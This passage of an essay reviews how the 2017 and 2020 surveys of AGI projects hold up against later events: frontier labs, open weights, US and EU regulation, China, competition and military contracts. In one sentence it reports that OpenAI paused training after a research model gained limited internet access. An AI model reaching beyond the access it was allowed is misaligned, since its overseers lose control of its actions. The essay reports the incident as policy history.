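The coding errors matter little to the survey's policy conclusions, which rest on broad patterns such as where most projects were and what kinds of institution ran them. Events since 2020 matter much more. Baum stated two of these conclusions in his 2017 abstract, that the concentration of projects in the United States and allied countries could simplify policymaking and that open-source code complicates it. Fitzgerald and colleagues credit him with two other ideas, a role for oversight of academic research and a possible link between AGI research and profit. They also present the grounds for cooperation between projects, and the absence of large government projects, as unchanged since 2017.

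### The four largest projects and the route through deep learning

Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that policymakers might do well to focus on the larger projects. Two of the four largest have ended. European funding for the Human Brain Project ran out in September 2023, and Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. Neuroscientists still use the data and software from both, but neither project came close to a general AI.

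The other two, DeepMind and OpenAI, now lead the field along with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, after both surveys. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, and the combined laboratory makes the Gemini models. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, launched ChatGPT in 2022, and in 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

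All three companies train very large neural networks. The survey left out such work unless the group doing it had declared AGI as its aim. This rule excluded fewer groups than one might expect, because DeepMind and OpenAI had declared that aim and Anthropic did not yet exist. The main omission was Google Brain. But because the rule selected groups by their declared aim, the 2017 list put DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI groups of companies such as Baidu and Facebook alongside cognitive architectures, brain simulations and hobby projects, with no sign that deep learning would overtake the other approaches. None of the seven attributes covered computing power or training data, which turned out to matter enormously.

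Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape "would look substantially different," with major consequences for policy. They left the question to future research. By 2023, other researchers were using different criteria for which organizations to count. In GovAI's *New Survey*, a poll of experts about safety practices, "AGI labs" meant mainly organizations with the stated goal of building AGI, but the pollsters added Microsoft and Meta because those companies trained similar large, general-purpose models.

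That rule would not have helped Baum much in 2017, when hardly any such models existed and the alternative was to list the whole of deep learning. The exclusion is harder to defend in the 2020 survey. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples, in May 2020, a month before data collection began. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched seven large technology companies, including Alibaba and Amazon, for AGI projects and found none. Nine months after they finished collecting data, Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that it aimed to make the world's leading AGI model (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022, *China's Advanced AI Research*). Baum has since written about large language models himself. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* listing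 includes his paper on the risk that they could take over from humans.

### Whose laws apply

Baum argued that a few governments that already cooperated could cover most of the field, because almost all the projects were in the United States or a country friendly to it. In 2020 the United States led 32 of the 72 projects, 13 of them in California.

The leading developers are still geographically concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has a Californian parent company. This concentration simplified policy in one way the survey did not foresee, because a single state could act. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

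Congress has done much less. In early December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Nine years after Baum's paper, the country with the clearest jurisdiction still had no such regulator. A government can regulate companies based in its country, but it also has a reason to hold back, since any restriction falls on its own industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of American AI firms.

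Governments can also regulate AI companies based on where they offer their models, not only where they develop them. Since August 2025 the European Union has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in its market, wherever they built them. A country with many customers and few developers can use the same approach, but a count of projects by country can't identify such countries.

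China is the larger problem for Baum's conclusion. Fitzgerald and colleagues found it involved in nine projects in 2020, six of them shared with the United States, and took this as a sign of a relationship "more cooperative than competitive." CSET's later study of Chinese research suggests less cooperation. Its researchers collected 850 papers from 370 Chinese institutions on topics they considered precursors to AGI, such as reasoning, memory and learning from few examples. Only 66 of the papers, about 8 percent, named an American affiliation. Many of those affiliations came from the career of Zhu Songchun, who ran a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, for 18 years before he became director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

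That institute opened in 2020 and is missing from the 2020 survey, perhaps because it was too new. In 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI. CSET also contradicts Fitzgerald and colleagues on China's 2017 national plan, which they had taken to be mainly about narrow AI. CSET reads the plan as treating general AI as a key to leading the world and gaining a "first-mover advantage." CSET's researchers read Chinese, so they are probably right about the plan, though they also set aside thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars.

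CSET's study also had a gap, since its researchers collected some papers on large language models but did not focus on them. It still undermines the idea that the United States and its allies could manage AGI development by themselves. In 2023, CSET warned that one-sided restrictions on AGI development and unverifiable agreements also carry risks. A treaty that includes China is much harder to achieve than the coordination among allies that the survey's map suggested.

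### From open code to open weights

Baum saw open-source code as the main exception to his argument about geography, because people could contribute to an open-source project from any country. By the recount, fewer than half of the projects active in 2017 published any code, but his reasoning does not depend on most projects doing so. The projects disagreed about whether openness was good. SingularityNET and two smaller projects wanted AGI research to be accessible to everyone, while the Human Brain Project worried about what militaries might do with its code.

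The meaning of openness has changed since then. For a cognitive architecture such as Soar, the code was most of the system, and a student with an ordinary computer could run it and try to improve it. For a large language model, the code is a small part. Most of what the model can do depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and training a leading model takes more computing power than any university has. The code alone isn't enough to reproduce the model, but anyone who has the weights can run it and adapt it to new purposes without paying to train it.

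The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, meaning customers use them over the internet without getting the weights. Open-weight models are somewhat weaker. Amazon released one called Ergo on December 1, 2026. It passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Ergo cost a tenth as much to run. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

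Baum was right that openness would weaken national control, although the mechanism is different and in one respect worse for regulators. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Models also move both into and out of the United States. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, which suggests that Americans were already using Chinese ones. A law that covered every developer in the United States would leave the Chinese models in circulation.

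### Review boards and profit

Baum saw an important role for the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed, because 20 of the 45 projects he surveyed were at universities. By 2020, the number of academic projects had fallen to 15 out of 72, and Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the role was smaller but still significant. They added that academic projects could become a "relatively insignificant" part of AGI policy if the decline continued.

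For the most capable models, that has happened. The essay Keep the Future Human describes how AI changed over about five years from a fairly pure research field into an engineering and product field, driven by some of the world's largest companies rather than by researchers. University boards would not review those companies' training runs.

University boards could still matter in China, where five Beijing institutions, three of them universities, contributed to about 70 percent of the papers in CSET's collection. They could also matter for research on downloaded models, since an academic group can remove an open-weight model's safeguards or connect it to laboratory equipment without any company's permission.

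Companies have also adopted a weaker form of the idea behind the boards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. American boards for experiments on people have force because federal rules require them for federally funded research, whereas OpenAI wrote its own rule and can change it. One of the three proposals in Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, which is closer to what Yampolskiy and Fox had in mind.

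Baum defined "profit-R&D synergy" as circumstances in which long-term research on AGI also brings in short-term profits, a problem that arises with companies much more than with universities. Companies usually limit research with a distant payoff because it competes for money with work that pays now. If they can sell each step toward AGI as a product, that limit disappears, and they have a reason to do more of the research and to oppose rules that would slow it.

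Fitzgerald and colleagues found only hints of this in 2020. AGi3, a small Californian company that aimed to develop and sell AGI, already had a conversational assistant on the market. The number of projects in private companies had also risen, from 32 to 39, but they noted that a general boom in AI could explain the rise. They saw nothing like the "massive synergies" in some other types of AI.

The commercial incentive is now very large. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year. Much of that pays for data centers that also run ordinary services, so it is not a budget for AGI research. By comparison, the Human Brain Project,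 one of the largest efforts on Baum's list, had expected $1 billion over ten years.

It is less clear whether this is profit-R&D synergy in Baum's strict sense, because revenue is not profit. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. The effect Baum was concerned about occurred anyway. Investors will pay for research if they expect profits later and can see customers now, so his definition was probably too narrow.

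Companies' resistance to regulation has been mixed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic endorsed the California law the same year. The two companies sell similar products, so the profit motive alone does not determine what regulation a company will accept.

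### Cooperation and the race

Baum found reason to hope that the projects would not race each other. In the model behind the survey, teams take fewer risks if they mind less about another team winning, and many of the projects claimed similar goals. Some also shared staff, parent organizations or software. Fitzgerald and colleagues drew the same conclusion three years later, though the projects they newly identified were less connected to the others.

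Personal connections between projects do not guarantee cooperation. The survey counted two projects as linked when the leader of one had once worked on the other. By that standard Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is closely linked to OpenAI, yet the two compete directly. People who leave a laboratory because they disagree with its direction take their knowledge with them, and may care more than a stranger would about who reaches AGI first.

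The shared goals were also less substantial than they looked. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists an "illusion of consensus" among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and the survey's humanitarian category is open to the same criticism. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, writing for GoodAI, one of the surveyed projects, were less optimistic than the survey. They expected competition to increase and perhaps to damage cooperation, although they thought ordinary progress in narrow AI was unlikely to start a "winner takes all" race.

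The leading companies now behave like competitors in most respects. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redaction is consistent with either guarding its lead or trying to avoid speeding up the race.

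Some cooperation remains. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior and published the results. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A company in an all-out race would be reluctant to pause with two rivals so close. But an eleven-day pause delays progress by a few weeks at most, and neither the pause nor the joint testing required a company to let a rival win. Baum's evidence supported the claim that competitors would share some safety work, but it was too weak to support the hope that they would not race.

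### Governments and militaries

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, and that governments would probably regulate AGI research more than drive it. But they noted that DARPA was funding work on brain-like computing and autonomous systems that might be a step toward AGI.

This matched the official American view at the time. In 2016 a White House committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI should have "little impact on current policy," a passage that appears in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The subject later moved into national security. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a discussion of how more capable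 AI could speed the spread of weapons of mass destruction and enable destabilizing military and cyber operations, though AGI, the participants' subject, remained a contested concept.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. All three of today's leading developers had known military connections in 2025, compared with none of the four largest projects in 2020.

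Under the contracts, the Pentagon is buying access to systems that companies developed mainly for other customers, and the companies have some say in the terms. The contracts do not show that the Pentagon is building an AGI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic from military supply chains because it would not lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The survey assumed that a government with strategic ambitions would have its own project, and it had no category for a government that relied on a private supplier.

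The description of governments as regulators was doubtful for China from the start. Hannas and colleagues call state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous" and write that the country's planners are aware of AI's role in warfare. In 2017 a national engineering laboratory led by Baidu announced that it would build a research platform for general AI. That year Baum listed Baidu as a corporate project with no known military connections. The listing was accurate under his rules, but policymakers could learn little from it about what the Chinese state wanted from the project.
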